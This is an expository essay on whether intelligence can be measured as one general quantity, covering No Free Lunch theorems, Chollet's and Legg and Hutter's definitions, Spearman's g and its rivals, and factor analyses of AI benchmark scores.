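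Similar theorems exist for learning from examples, and *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) describes two. In the first, every method for sorting items into two classes gets 50% of unseen examples right on average, taken over all possible ways of labelling the items. In the second, every learning method has some task on which it probably does badly although another method does perfectly.

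These theorems would rule out general ability only if the world were as disorderly as the average over all possible functions. Nearly all of those functions are random noise, from which nobody could learn anything, but real data have patterns. Goldblum and colleagues used trained neural networks to compress the labels of real datasets far more than random labels could be compressed. They also rearranged tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays, into pictures and trained image-recognition networks on them. The networks learned to predict the correct labels, although the tables had no spatial structure. This suggests that very different subjects share some structure that a single learner can exploit.

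Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, agrees that the theorems don't claim all problems are equally likely. But he warns that finding structure in the world doesn't by itself show which algorithm to use, because the algorithm has to fit that particular structure. For example, researchers usually choose between learning methods by holding back some data and picking the method that predicts it best. Averaged over all possible problems, picking the method that predicts it worst would do just as well. No scientist would do that, but preferring the better predictor relies on an assumption about the world that Wolpert says is very hard to write down.

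Assuming a preference for simplicity is not enough either, at least for search. Everitt and colleagues averaged performance over functions, giving more weight to those with short programs, much as universal intelligence does. Some algorithms then beat others, but under mild conditions no algorithm that a computer can run finds the maximum much faster than random search. General-purpose systems must therefore owe some of their usefulness to more specific facts about the problems people have.

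So Legg and Hutter are right that the theorems don't refute their measure, because it doesn't treat all environments alike. The theorems do refute the idea that a system can be good at problems in general without any assumption about which problems are likely. One system can be better than another across an enormous range of real tasks, but not across every conceivable task.

### Learning efficiently

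François Chollet, the creator of ARC-AGI, accepts this limit and builds his definition around it. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) begins by criticizing the measurement of skill, because developers can make a system skilled at any task they know in advance, either by programming in the solution or by supplying huge amounts of practice. OpenAI's Dota 2 program, for example, beat top human players after 45,000 years' worth of play at that video game. But it could only play a version with 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and less skilled players found reliable ways to beat it within days of the public getting access.

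Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns what it already has into new skills. Measuring it requires four things:

- the scope, meaning the range of tasks in question
- the system's priors, or the knowledge built into it at the start
- its experience, such as the number of games it has played
- the difficulty of generalising from that experience to the new task

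Chollet would call one program more intelligent than another if both started with the same knowledge and reached the same standard at an unfamiliar game, but the first needed ten games and the second needed ten million. He would give a champion chess program little credit for its chess if it could not learn anything else.

The scope still has to be chosen, and Chollet says the value of one scope over another is "entirely subjective". He thinks even human intelligence is general only within a limited scope, just as a fit person can run, swim and climb but could not survive on Venus. People are very good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but when researchers asked for the longest route, people did worse than a simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining point. People also solve puzzles about two-dimensional shapes well but can hardly solve four-dimensional ones.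 Chollet concludes that "universal intelligence" is an unsound goal for AI research, and that developers who want human-like AI should measure it on human tasks.

Chollet and Legg and Hutter disagree about what to score as well as about weights. Legg and Hutter considered an agent that looks up all its answers in an absurdly large precomputed table, and said they wouldn't care how it worked if it succeeded in a wide range of environments. To Chollet, such a table would be stored skill, and the intelligence would belong to whoever compiled it. Anyone who adds up scores must first decide whether to score performance or learning. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, takes the middle position that learning skills efficiently is a sign of intelligence, but that the everyday notion of intelligence probably doesn't reduce to it.

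Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had offered a related definition in 2008, describing intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". Optimization here means steering the world towards outcomes that the agent prefers, and Yudkowsky proposed measuring it by how small a target the agent hits. If there are 1,024 possible outcomes and an agent reliably gets one of its four favourites, the target covers 1/256 of the possibilities, which is 8 bits of optimization because 256 is 2^8. "Efficient" means that the agent does this with limited time and resources. "Cross-domain" excludes systems like Deep Blue, and also bees and beavers, which build hives and dams by instinct but, unlike humans, cannot learn to build both.

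The definition suits comparisons between species particularly well. People outperform chimpanzees at engineering, medicine, trade and mathematics, none of which existed while the human brain was evolving. The most likely explanation is that these activities share a good deal of mental work, such as planning and learning from error, that human brains do better. If most tasks that matter share such work, an agent that improves at it will score higher under nearly any reasonable set of weights. But how much work different tasks share is an empirical question, and tasks have sometimes shared less than people expected. Chollet notes that many researchers in the 1970s thought chess required the full range of human reasoning, but a machine later mastered it by searching through moves.

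Yudkowsky's phrase leaves three choices open. The first is how to divide the possible outcomes into units to count. Dividing one part of the possibilities more finely changes the number of bits, just as splitting maths into three subjects changed the averages. The second is how to weigh one resource against another, because one agent may use less time and another less energy. The third is how to combine scores from different domains, such as 8 bits in one and 3 bits in another.

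### Generality instead of intelligence

In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) propose measuring generality directly instead of intelligence. They argue that people who test AI for intelligence tend to assume both that a fixed set of tasks captures it and that a real inner quality explains success on those tasks. They see little support for either assumption. They also compared models' results on ARC-AGI with their ratings on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, and found that models that scored higher on one often didn't score higher on the other.

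Their basic measure is a model's expected performance on a task drawn at random from a distribution $Q$, which specifies how likely each task is:

$$E_G(M) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim Q}[f_M(t)]$$

Here $f_M(t)$ is the performance of model $M$ on task $t$, from 0 to 1. Like Legg and Hutter's formula, this is a weighted average of performance over tasks. Legg and Hutter derive the weights from program length, whereas Dhar and colleagues leave the weighting $Q$ open. Dhar and colleagues give the example of an engineer who builds a robot to be good at handball, badminton and polo. The engineer doesn't have to assume any inner "athletic intelligence", but still needs the list of sports.

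Dhar and colleagues ask only for a diverse and representative sample of tasks. The sample could represent, for example, the requests that a company's customers make or the work that people do for pay, and that choice can change the ranking. An openly stated $Q$ still has an advantage over a reference machine, because a customer can check whether the tasks resemble the work they need done.

A second measure, generality, is used alongside the average because a model that fails only on the hardest tasks can have the same average as one that fails only on trivial ones. To calculate it, researchers plot each model's success rate against task difficulty and measure how widely its successes are spread. Generality is 1 divided by that spread, so a model that succeeds at everything up to some level of difficulty and fails beyond it counts as more general than one with scattered successes.

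A generality score cannot rank models on its own. Suppose that one model solves every task up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder, while another solves every task up to difficulty 2. The second model can do everything the first can and more, but its generality is lower, about 1.2 against 3.5, because its successes cover a wider range of difficulty. Generality also depends on the difficulty scale. Dhar and colleagues require only that difficulty rise with the resources needed to solve a task, and many scales meet that requirement. Stretching one part of such a scale can change which of two models has the higher generality, even though each model still solves the same tasks as before.

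## The general factor in human test scores

Legg and Hutter's formula, Chollet's scope and Dhar's weighting all require someone to choose how much each task counts. That choice matters much less when psychologists rank people, because people's scores on different mental tests all correlate positively, a pattern called the positive manifold. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall in perfect step, and a correlation of 0 means that they have no such relationship.

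### Spearman's table

In *General Intelligence* (1904), the English psychologist Charles Spearman compared boys' exam results at a small preparatory school with their musical talent and their ability to tell two nearly identical tones apart. These are the correlations he found. "English" covers everything the school taught in English, including history and geography. The figures for pitch come from just 22 boys.

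| | Classics | French | English | Maths | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | – | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | 0.83 | – | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | – | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Maths | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | – | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | – | 0.40 |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 | – |

Every correlation is positive, but it was their regularity that struck Spearman most. Suppose that one general ability lies behind all six results, that subject $i$ correlates with it at $g_i$, and that the subjects have nothing else in common. Any two subjects then correlate at

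$$r_{ij} = g_i \, g_j$$

If a single general factor explains the correlations between school subjects, and classics depends on it more than maths does, classics should correlate more strongly than maths with each of the other subjects, and always by the same ratio. The ratio is nearly the same for French (1.24), English (1.22) and music (1.24), but much higher for pitch (1.47).

Spearman concluded that dissimilar subjects correlate only because they all draw on "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". He also found an exception in the same school, where Latin grammar and Latin translation had something in common that the French exams lacked, and vice versa. Larger studies found many more such clusters, and psychologists gave up the idea that tests share nothing except g. Most now use a hierarchy, with g at the top, broad abilities such as memory and processing speed in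 the middle, and the skills specific to each test at the bottom.

Spearman's work gave rise to factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying variables that could reproduce a table of correlations. A close relative, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much as possible of their variance, or the spread between people. If $k$ tests all correlate with one another at $r$, the first component captures this share of the variance:

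$$\frac{1 + (k-1)\,r}{k}$$

The first component would capture only 10% of the variance in ten unrelated tests, but it captures about 68% in Spearman's table. In modern sets of tests, the general factor typically accounts for 40% to 60%, according to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* (Conway, Kovacs and colleagues, 2021). *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* (Deary, Cox and Hill, 2021) puts it at about 40%, citing John Carroll's reanalysis of more than 400 studies. Carroll found a general factor in every one, even where the original researchers had reported none.

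Different sets of tests also yield nearly the same g. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer 2026) cites research in which the general factors from independently built sets correlated above 0.95, so two psychologists who disagree about which tests to use can still rank people in almost the same order. This is good evidence for D'Ambrosio and Hedden's suggestion that overall rankings might work for "intelligent" because very uneven profiles are unlikely in people.

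### What g predicts

Intelligence tests at age 11 predict national exam results at 16, with correlations of up to 0.8. They also predict health, though much less closely. Deary and colleagues report that an advantage of 15 IQ points in youth is associated with a 20% to 25% lower risk of death and of many illnesses over the following decades. That corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.15 to 0.2 with death from any cause.

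Estimates of the correlation between g and job performance have fallen. An influential 1998 review put it at 0.51, and a later reanalysis of twentieth-century data put it at 0.31. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (Sackett et al., 2023) combined 153 samples from this century, totaling 40,740 people. It found a correlation of 0.16, or 0.22 after correcting for unreliable performance ratings and for the narrow range of ability in some samples. At 0.22, g accounts for about 5% of the variance in job performance.

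A person's profile of specific abilities can matter to an employer as much as g. *Exploring the Relationship between Cognitive Ability Tilt and Job Performance* describes research in which abilities such as verbal comprehension and numerical facility were at least as important as g for predicting job performance.

### Why a summary need not be a cause

Krakauer distinguishes psychometric g, a statistical regularity in test scores, from psychological g, a single mental capacity that would explain the regularity. Hardly anyone disputes that psychometric g exists, but psychological g needs separate evidence, because a variable can summarise a set of measurements without causing any of them.

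The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2007), in *g, a Statistical Myth*, illustrates this with a factor analysis of ten attributes of cars. The first factor rises with price, weight, horsepower and nearly everything else except fuel economy, so it roughly measures how big a car is. The factor is a useful summary, but it doesn't make a car heavy.

Stephen Jay Gould wrote that g was a necessary product of the statistical method. Deary and colleagues rightly call this incorrect, although there is some truth in it. Whenever all the correlations in a table are positive, the mathematics guarantees a general factor to which every test contributes positively, so finding the factor adds no evidence beyond the correlations. But the mathematics doesn't make the correlations positive. Carroll's 400 studies could have shown that people who were good at one thing were worse at another. Shalizi suspects that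 test design partly explains the positive correlations, because a new test that didn't correlate with the established ones would never gain acceptance as an intelligence test.

The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in the 1910s that positive correlations can arise without any general ability. Suppose that the mind contains 1,000 small abilities, all independent of one another, so that being strong in one says nothing about the others. Each test draws on a random half of them, and a person's score is the sum of the abilities it draws on. Two tests then use about 500 abilities each and share about 250, so they correlate at 250/500, or 0.5. More generally, if one test draws on a fraction $p_1$ of the abilities and another on a fraction $p_2$, Tredoux (2025), in *A gaggle of g's*, gives the expected correlation as

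$$r_{12} = \sqrt{p_1 \, p_2}$$

If ten tests each draw on a random half of the same set of abilities, the first component accounts for 55% of the variance in scores, well within the range for real tests. Yet only about one in a thousand of those abilities contributes to all ten tests, and together these shared abilities make up a five-hundredth of each score.

Shalizi simulated a less tidy version, with 2,766 independent abilities, 11 tests that drew on different numbers of them, and 1,000 imaginary people. A single factor accounted for 47.8% of the variance in the first run and an average of 29% over 1,000 repetitions. The first run also passed a standard check for whether one factor is enough to explain the correlations, a check that real intelligence tests fail. Shalizi doesn't offer this as a realistic picture of the mind. He accepts that a general cause might exist, but concludes that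 the correlations are no evidence for one.

Thomson's model can also explain why different sets of tests agree. If two sets each contained twenty tests, and each test drew on a random half of the model's elements, the total scores on the two sets would correlate at about 0.95.

"Smarter" would still be a useful word in Thomson's world. Each person's total across all 1,000 abilities would correlate at about 0.95 with their average on the ten tests, and people with higher totals would tend to do better on any new test of the same kind. We can therefore rank people by g and use the ranking to make predictions without deciding what causes g.

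### Mutualism and process overlap

Thomson never said what his small abilities were. Two newer theories do without a general ability but say more about how the mind works.

*A dynamical model of general intelligence* (van der Maas et al., 2006) proposed mutualism, the idea that abilities help one another grow. A child who knows more words can follow more explanations and so learns to reason better, and better reasoning helps the child work out the meanings of new words. In a simplified version, two abilities start out independent, and each ends up at its own starting level plus a quarter of the other's final level. Their final levels then correlate at about 0.47.

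Mutualism predicts that people who start out better at one ability will improve more at others. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* (Kievit and colleagues, 2017) tested 785 people aged 14 to 25, 566 of them twice, about a year and a half apart. Those who began with better vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and those who began with better reasoning gained more in vocabulary. A mutualism model fitted these changes better than a model based on g. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children* (Kievit, Hofman and Nation, 2019) found the same in 227 children aged 6 to 8. These studies are good evidence that abilities help each other grow, but they cover only two abilities, and something else could still cause much of the correlation between them.

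Process overlap theory, proposed by Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway, is closer to Thomson's. They and their colleagues hold that answering a test item takes several mental processes. Some are specific to a domain, such as handling words or shapes. Others are executive processes that many kinds of test require, such as keeping a goal in mind and ignoring distractions. Tests correlate because they often draw on the same executive processes, although no single process is necessary for every item.

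The theory also treats executive processes as a bottleneck. Suppose someone has a 90% chance of meeting a puzzle's spatial demands and a 50% chance of meeting its demands on attention. They will solve it 45% of the time, and better spatial skill cannot raise that above 50%. Unlike Thomson's model, the theory explains why tests in the same domain correlate especially strongly. Its weak point is its account of executive processes, which Conway and colleagues admit the original theory treated as "a black box".

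The theories make different predictions about tests that each measure only one thing, which nobody has managed to build. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* explains that if the correlations come from tests sharing processes, they would vanish on such tests. Under mutualism they would remain, because the abilities themselves have become correlated.

### The case for a real general ability

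Tredoux argues that Thomson assumed what he was supposed to explain. In Thomson's model, any of the small abilities can help with any test, so each is already a piece of general ability. His formula is also Spearman's in another form, since $\sqrt{p_1 p_2}$ equals $g_1 g_2$ when each $g$ is the square root of the corresponding $p$. Tredoux asks why anyone should prefer many little g's to a single large one. He also points out that hard problems have steps that depend on one another. Adding more independent abilities won't solve such a problem unless something coordinates them, and any explanation of general intelligence would have to include that coordination.

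The point about coordination is a serious problem for Thomson, but less of one for process overlap theory, which gives executive processes a central role. The point about the formula favours neither Thomson's model nor Spearman's. Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary (2013) call the two models "statistically indistinguishable" in *Measuring mental capacity*, so test scores alone can't decide between them.

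Defenders of g therefore look for evidence outside the scores, especially in genetics. Deary and colleagues describe a study of seven cognitive tests in which a general genetic factor explained 58% of the genetic variance on average, though this ranged from 9% to 95% for individual tests. However, *Genomic insights into the shared and distinct genetic architecture of cognitive function* found that a single genetic factor fitted 12 cognitive measures poorly, while three correlated factors fitted much better. Even a strong genetic factor would not show that g measures something real. Shalizi observes that height and blood fat are both heritable, so their sum is heritable too, although it measures nothing.

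Evidence from schooling can also support either view. Studies find that education improves particular skills but find no direct effect on g. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* notes that schooling seems not to change g if g is a cause, but that the same findings would be expected if g emerges from narrower abilities.

Deary and colleagues think g is important, but they write that its cause is still a mystery. That seems right, because psychological g is one of several explanations that fit psychometric g, which is one of the best-replicated findings in psychology.

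### From people to other minds

Even if g turned out to be a real cause, it would be a cause of differences between people. Suppose that, among both squirrels and people, individuals with a better memory for buried nuts also tend to be better at puzzles. Each species then has a positive manifold. But if every squirrel beats every person at finding nuts and loses to every person at puzzles, the correlation across the two species is negative. We could not use a general factor from either species to decide how to weigh finding nuts against solving puzzles when comparing a squirrel with a person.

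Krakauer notes that there is some evidence of a general factor in mice. This factor can help show which mice are smarter than other mice, but even the top-ranked mouse has no position in the human ranking. Researchers can also compare whole species by giving each species a single score on each test. A general factor in those scores would be a separate finding from g in mice or g in people, and scientists still debate what general intelligence across species is. Researchers must also make sure that a test measures the same thing in each species. For example, a puzzle box that measures reasoning in a monkey may mostly measure grip in an animal without hands.

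Psychologists call this requirement measurement invariance. A test meets it if test-takers with the same level of ability have the same chance of each score, whichever group they belong to. In a simple factor model, the score on test $j$ is

$$x_j = \tau_j + \lambda_j \, g + \varepsilon_j$$

where $\tau_j$ sets the baseline, $\lambda_j$ is how strongly the test depends on g, and $\varepsilon_j$ is everything else. Comparing groups on g requires $\tau_j$ and $\lambda_j$ to be the same in each group. An English vocabulary test fails this if one group grew up speaking Hungarian, because equally able people will get different scores.

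Invariance is hard to establish even among people. Shalizi, citing the psychologist Roger Millsap, explains that if two groups really differ in ability and an IQ test measures it equally well in both, the test should generally predict outcomes such as grades differently for each group. Predicting them in the same way is then a sign of bias, though researchers often cite it as evidence that a test is unbiased.

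Invariance is a much less plausible assumption for AI systems. In 2003 Pritika Sanghi and David Dowe reported on a program of about 960 lines, written as an undergraduate project, that scored above the human average of 100 on some IQ tests. It recognised common types of question, such as filling in the next number in a series, and could do nothing else. For this program, $\lambda_j$ was zero, and the whole score came from the other terms.

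Modern language models can do much more than that program, so their high scores on IQ tests are less misleading. But an IQ is a position among people. A score of 130 means doing better than about 98% of them, and anything else it suggests about the person depends on correlations found in people. Suppose recalling long strings of digits correlates at 0.5 with reasoning. Someone three standard deviations above average at recall would then probably be about one and a half above average at reasoning. A computer can recall a million digits, but that gives no reason to expect it to reason well.

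An IQ test shows that a model can solve the problems on it. To infer more, researchers would need data from AI models showing which abilities correlate across them. Specialists in human intelligence have mostly left this work to others. Their main scientific society, the International Society for Intelligence Research, is interested in other species but says that AI is "not currently a focus" (ISIR, 2026).

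## Whether AI models share a general factor

Since 2023, several groups have analysed AI models' benchmark scores the way psychologists analyse people's test scores, treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test. All of them found that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. They disagree about how many factors are needed to describe the scores, and nobody has established why the scores are correlated.

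### The first studies

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed the scores of 29 language models on 27 tasks. The correlations between tasks were mostly positive and averaged 0.56, but three factors described the scores better than one. Burnell and colleagues interpreted the factors as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word of a text). Together the factors accounted for 82% of the variance. The three-factor model fitted the data poorly by the usual standards, as expected with so few language models, but a second method better suited to small samples sorted most of the tasks into the same three groups.

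Models with further training to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and worse at language modelling (−0.50). The same training may therefore improve one ability and harm another, which could not happen if models differed in only one way. Even so, the three factors correlated with one another, with values from 0.22 to 0.51. In a component analysis of those correlations, the first component accounts for about 60% of the variance, so a general factor could sit above the three, as g sits above broad abilities such as memory in people.

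A much larger study found a stronger general factor. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, started with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard, removed those too similar to others, and compared the remaining 591 on 12 tests. Every correlation between tests was positive, averaging 0.73. The general factor accounted for 66% of the variance, but a statistical model with only one factor fitted poorly. The one that fitted acceptably also had a second, smaller factor for knowledge and reading, plus three extra links between pairs of similar tests.

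The average correlation of 0.73 is well above the 0.45 to 0.50 typical of people, but the choice of tests explains much of the difference. Nine of the 12 tests came from a single benchmark, MMLU, a collection of exam questions on many academic subjects. None tested spatial reasoning, memory or speed. Many were also far too long for a person to sit through, and longer tests give more reliable scores, which raises correlations. On the six shortest tests the average fell to 0.63, close to the 0.55 to 0.60 that Ilić and Gignac cite for verbal tests in people. They called their factor "artificial general ability" because they could not tell whether it reflected intelligence or achievement, meaning knowledge and skills the models acquired in training.

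### Evidence for one factor and for two

The largest recent analysis, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026), covered 156 models and ten widely used benchmarks. It found that one factor was enough, accounting for 75% of the variance and correlating with every benchmark at more than 0.76.

Haznitrama and colleagues took this as a sign that the benchmarks were redundant, so they adapted three tests that psychologists use on people and gave them to ten models. The models' combined scores correlated at 0.86 with their average on standard benchmarks. In one of the three, a reasoning test called Raven's matrices, the test-taker picks the shape that completes a pattern. When the models saw the patterns as images, their scores on this test correlated with the benchmark average at only 0.09. With ten models, however, the true correlation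 could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. The models were also generally worse with images than with text, so the test may have measured how well they process images more than how well they reason.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared benchmarks in pairs and found a median correlation of 0.73 between models' rankings. When it sorted the benchmarks into maths, coding, reasoning and other, the median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Coding rankings therefore predict maths rankings nearly as well as rankings on another maths test do. Some of these correlations are based on as few as five models, and they depend on which models took both tests. A model from 2025 will outrank one from 2019 on nearly any benchmark, so including both raises the correlation.

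A more varied set of tests gives a weaker general factor and a hint of a second one. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines 39 benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* ran a component analysis on the index's data for benchmarks created since 2023. The first component captured about half the variance, and all the benchmarks listed for it had positive weights of similar size.

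The second component was barely larger than random data would produce. Models scored high on it if they were good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer to do office work, but comparatively weak at vision and very hard maths. A colleague of the author recognised this pattern as describing Anthropic's Claude models. The five highest-scoring models were all Claude models and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so the component might equally reflect a difference between the two developers. All ten date from 2024 and 2025, and the pattern may not hold for their successors.

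### Whether the general factor is weakening

Krakauer studied how the general factor changed over time. Nineteen models had complete results on five benchmarks: MMLU, GPQA Diamond, GSM8K (school maths problems), MATH (competition maths) and HumanEval (programming). The first component accounted for 90% of the variance in their scores. If the scores were randomly shuffled, it would account for more than 41% only one time in twenty.

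Part of that 90% comes from general progress. Newer models are better at nearly everything, so two benchmarks can correlate across several years of models even if they have nothing else in common. Release date accounted for 47% of the variance in GSM8K scores and 72% in GPQA scores. Release date alone would therefore produce a correlation of 0.58 between the two, the square root of 0.47 × 0.72.

Krakauer removed this effect by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysing how far each model was above or below the line. All the correlations were still positive, and the first component still captured 77% of the variance. A model that scores above the trend on one of these benchmarks therefore tends to score above the trend on the others.

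Krakauer's main claim is that the general factor rose while every developer was building larger versions of the same kind of model, then fell as developers began to specialise. The evidence is the share of the variance that the first component explains in each of four periods. The analysis of four benchmarks leaves out GPQA.

| Period | Share on four benchmarks | Share on five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
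| February 2019 to February 2023 | 79% (3 models) | – |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 92% (8 models) | 92% (7 models) |
| April to September 2024 | 80% (7 models) | 77% (7 models) |
| From September 2024 | 64% (4 models) | – |

The fall from 92% to 64% depends on the four models in the last period. If four models had random scores on four benchmarks, the first component would explain about 60% of the variance on average, so 64% is almost no evidence of anything. Krakauer acknowledges that no statistical test is possible with so few models.

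Krakauer also added the models one at a time in order of release and recalculated the share after each. It stayed above 90%, peaking at 95.5% in early 2024 and ending at 93.3%. This cumulative analysis has the opposite problem, because the early models, which are bad at everything, stay in the sample and could hide a recent decline.

The fall from 92% to 77% on five benchmarks is better evidence, since it compares seven models with seven others. The first period lasted thirteen months and the second about six, so general progress had more time to inflate the first figure, although Krakauer argues that both periods were too short for progress to explain the fall. Average scores also rose from 59% to 80%, which left models less room to differ before they reached the top of the scale. Either change could weaken the correlations even if the models were no more specialised.

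Krakauer then looked for smaller groups of abilities by removing the first component and correlating what was left of the scores. MATH and GPQA formed a reasoning cluster (correlation 0.59), and GSM8K and HumanEval formed a cluster for carrying out procedures (0.53). Correlations between the two clusters were mostly negative, including −0.80 between GSM8K and GPQA. Krakauer concludes that, beneath the general factor, improvement on one kind of task trades off against improvement on another.

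The negative correlations don't show such a trade-off, because removing the general component amounts to comparing each of a model's scores with its own overall level, and no model can be above its own average at everything. If five benchmarks have equal weights and equal leftover variance, the leftover correlations must average −0.25, regardless of the models. Krakauer's average was −0.24. A model can have a negative leftover score in school maths and still be better at it than every earlier model.

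The clusters may be real, because the arithmetic determines only the average correlation, not which benchmarks cluster together. But they are small. All components after the first together account for 10% of the variance, and in Krakauer's comparison with shuffled data, a second component was never large enough to count as a factor. The reasoning cluster was also unstable, as its correlation fell from 0.92 in the period to March 2024 to 0.13 in the next.

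### What the benchmarks measure

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its designers say it measures. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) applies two long-standing requirements from psychology to AI benchmarks. Tests of the same ability should correlate with one another (convergent validity), and they should do so more strongly than they correlate with tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). If a maths benchmark predicts history scores as well as it predicts scores on other maths benchmarks, it gives no evidence of a separate mathematical ability.

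AI benchmarks tend to meet the first requirement better than the second. Epoch AI's correlations within and across categories differ by only 0.11. In Ilić and Gignac's data, two sets of elementary maths questions from MMLU correlated at just 0.35, while one of them correlated at 0.68 with questions about health. Both maths sets were short, which explains some of this but not all. In Burnell and colleagues' data, TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, correlated at 0.92 with school maths problems. Its scores therefore mostly reflected how good a model was at reasoning, rather than how truthful it was.

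One general ability behind all the scores would produce weak discriminant validity, but so would an error that the scores share. According to Kearns, benchmarks can mislead because models may have seen the questions in training, some of the official answers are wrong, and rewording a question can change a model's score. Kearns suggests that combining many benchmarks can overcome such problems. This works for independent errors, such as wrong answers in a single benchmark, but not if a developer trains a model on material that resembles all the popular benchmarks. Every score then rises, and the shared inflation appears in a factor analysis as general ability.

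### Other ways to get a general factor

Removing the effect of release date does not remove the effect of scale, because models released on the same day can differ greatly in size. A larger model trained on more text is usually better at most tasks. Kearns argues that the dominant factor in such studies is largely a stand-in for scale, which has no counterpart in human intelligence research. Kearns therefore built a statistical model in which scale affects several distinct abilities and those abilities affect the scores. After accounting for complexity, it fitted results from a public leaderboard better than ordinary factor analysis did. It also predicted scores on benchmarks not used to fit it more accurately than a method based on principal components.

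Ilić and Gignac found that a model's number of parameters, the values that training adjusts, correlated with their general factor at 0.54. This corresponds to about 29% of the variance, and the gains were largest among small models. So the factor is more than a measure of parameter count. But scale also includes the amount of training data, and they had too few figures on that to assess its effect.

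Shared training data could produce a general factor, just as Thomson's many small abilities could. Developers train models on overlapping collections of internet text, and a model that has learned more of the facts and techniques in that text will tend to do better on every benchmark, even if learning one fact or technique makes it no easier to learn another.

The strength of the factor also depends on which benchmarks researchers choose. Most of the early ones were written questions with answers that a computer could check. When Krakauer added MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, to the other five benchmarks, the first component's share fell from 90% to 62%, though only nine models had results on all six. Epoch AI's figure of about half comes from a set that includes video, computer use and a factory-building game. These percentages describe particular sets of models and tests, so they don't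 measure how general AI is.

### Deep and contingent explanations

Developers could also create a general factor by working on everything at once. Epoch AI contrasts two explanations for why benchmark scores rise together. On the "deep" explanation, a single ability governs how well models do at tasks that look unrelated, and developers can only raise that ability, which makes the model better at everything. On the "contingent" explanation, models have many separate abilities, and improving each one takes completely different work. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things and developers pay for all the work.

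A country with a large sports budget may win more medals in both rowing and cycling, even though training its rowers does nothing for its cyclists. Medals in the two sports would correlate across countries, and a factor analysis would find a general factor. This factor would help predict which countries win medals, but it would measure how much they spend on sport.

Each explanation fits some AI systems. DeepMind's AlphaGo was superhuman at the board game Go and could do nothing else. Language models, by contrast, learned to predict the next word of ordinary web text and then outperformed specialised programs at many language tasks that researchers had previously worked on separately.

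Epoch AI regards the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent explanation. Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced maths as a result. Developers also spend heavily on specialised training data, including practice environments for particular industries. They would have less reason to do so if improving one ability readily improved the rest. But Epoch AI notes that this evidence is also inconclusive, because training in those environments might improve other abilities too.

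One way to tell the explanations apart is to test models on unusual tasks that developers have not trained them for. If the deep explanation is right, scores on these tasks should still follow the general factor. But outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they can't be sure which tasks are new to the models. Selection is also a problem, because new benchmarks attract more attention when the best models do badly on them.

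The results so far are mixed. Models' scores on teamwork with other AI agents, which may be an unusual test, closely followed an index of general capability. That supports the deep explanation, unless developers had been training their models to work together. Haznitrama and colleagues' study found a near-zero correlation for Raven's matrices, which supports the contingent explanation, but it covered only ten models.

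Both explanations predict positive correlations across finished models, so training experiments would be a more direct test than further correlations. Researchers could take identical copies of a model, train one on coding and another on medical questions, and measure how much each improved at other tasks. The answer could also lie between the two explanations, with training helping related tasks a lot and distant tasks a little.

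Knowing which explanation is right matters a great deal for predicting how a model will do at work nobody has trained it for, though it makes little difference for ranking existing models on familiar kinds of work. Epoch AI expects that, if the contingent explanation is closer to the truth, models will keep improving at a wide range of tasks, but only while developers can afford each improvement.

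### The argument from the bitter lesson

In *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), the writer Scott Alexander defends treating intelligence as one thing. He first argues that a concept can be useful without naming a single underlying substance. The boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother, which is shorthand for saying he would beat her at lifting weights, wrestling, gripping and countless other things. There may be no answer to whether Tyson is stronger than the bodybuilder Arnold Schwarzenegger, because each might win at different things. "Strength" is still a useful word because different kinds of strength are correlated. If arm strength had nothing to do with grip strength or winning fights, it would be better to drop the word.

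Intelligence passes the same test in people, according to Alexander. Scores on the verbal and maths halves of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, correlate at 0.72, and people's left and right grip strengths correlate at 0.76. Epoch AI's median correlation of 0.73 between AI benchmarks is close to both, so by Alexander's standard "smarter" is as useful for comparing language models as "stronger" is for comparing people.

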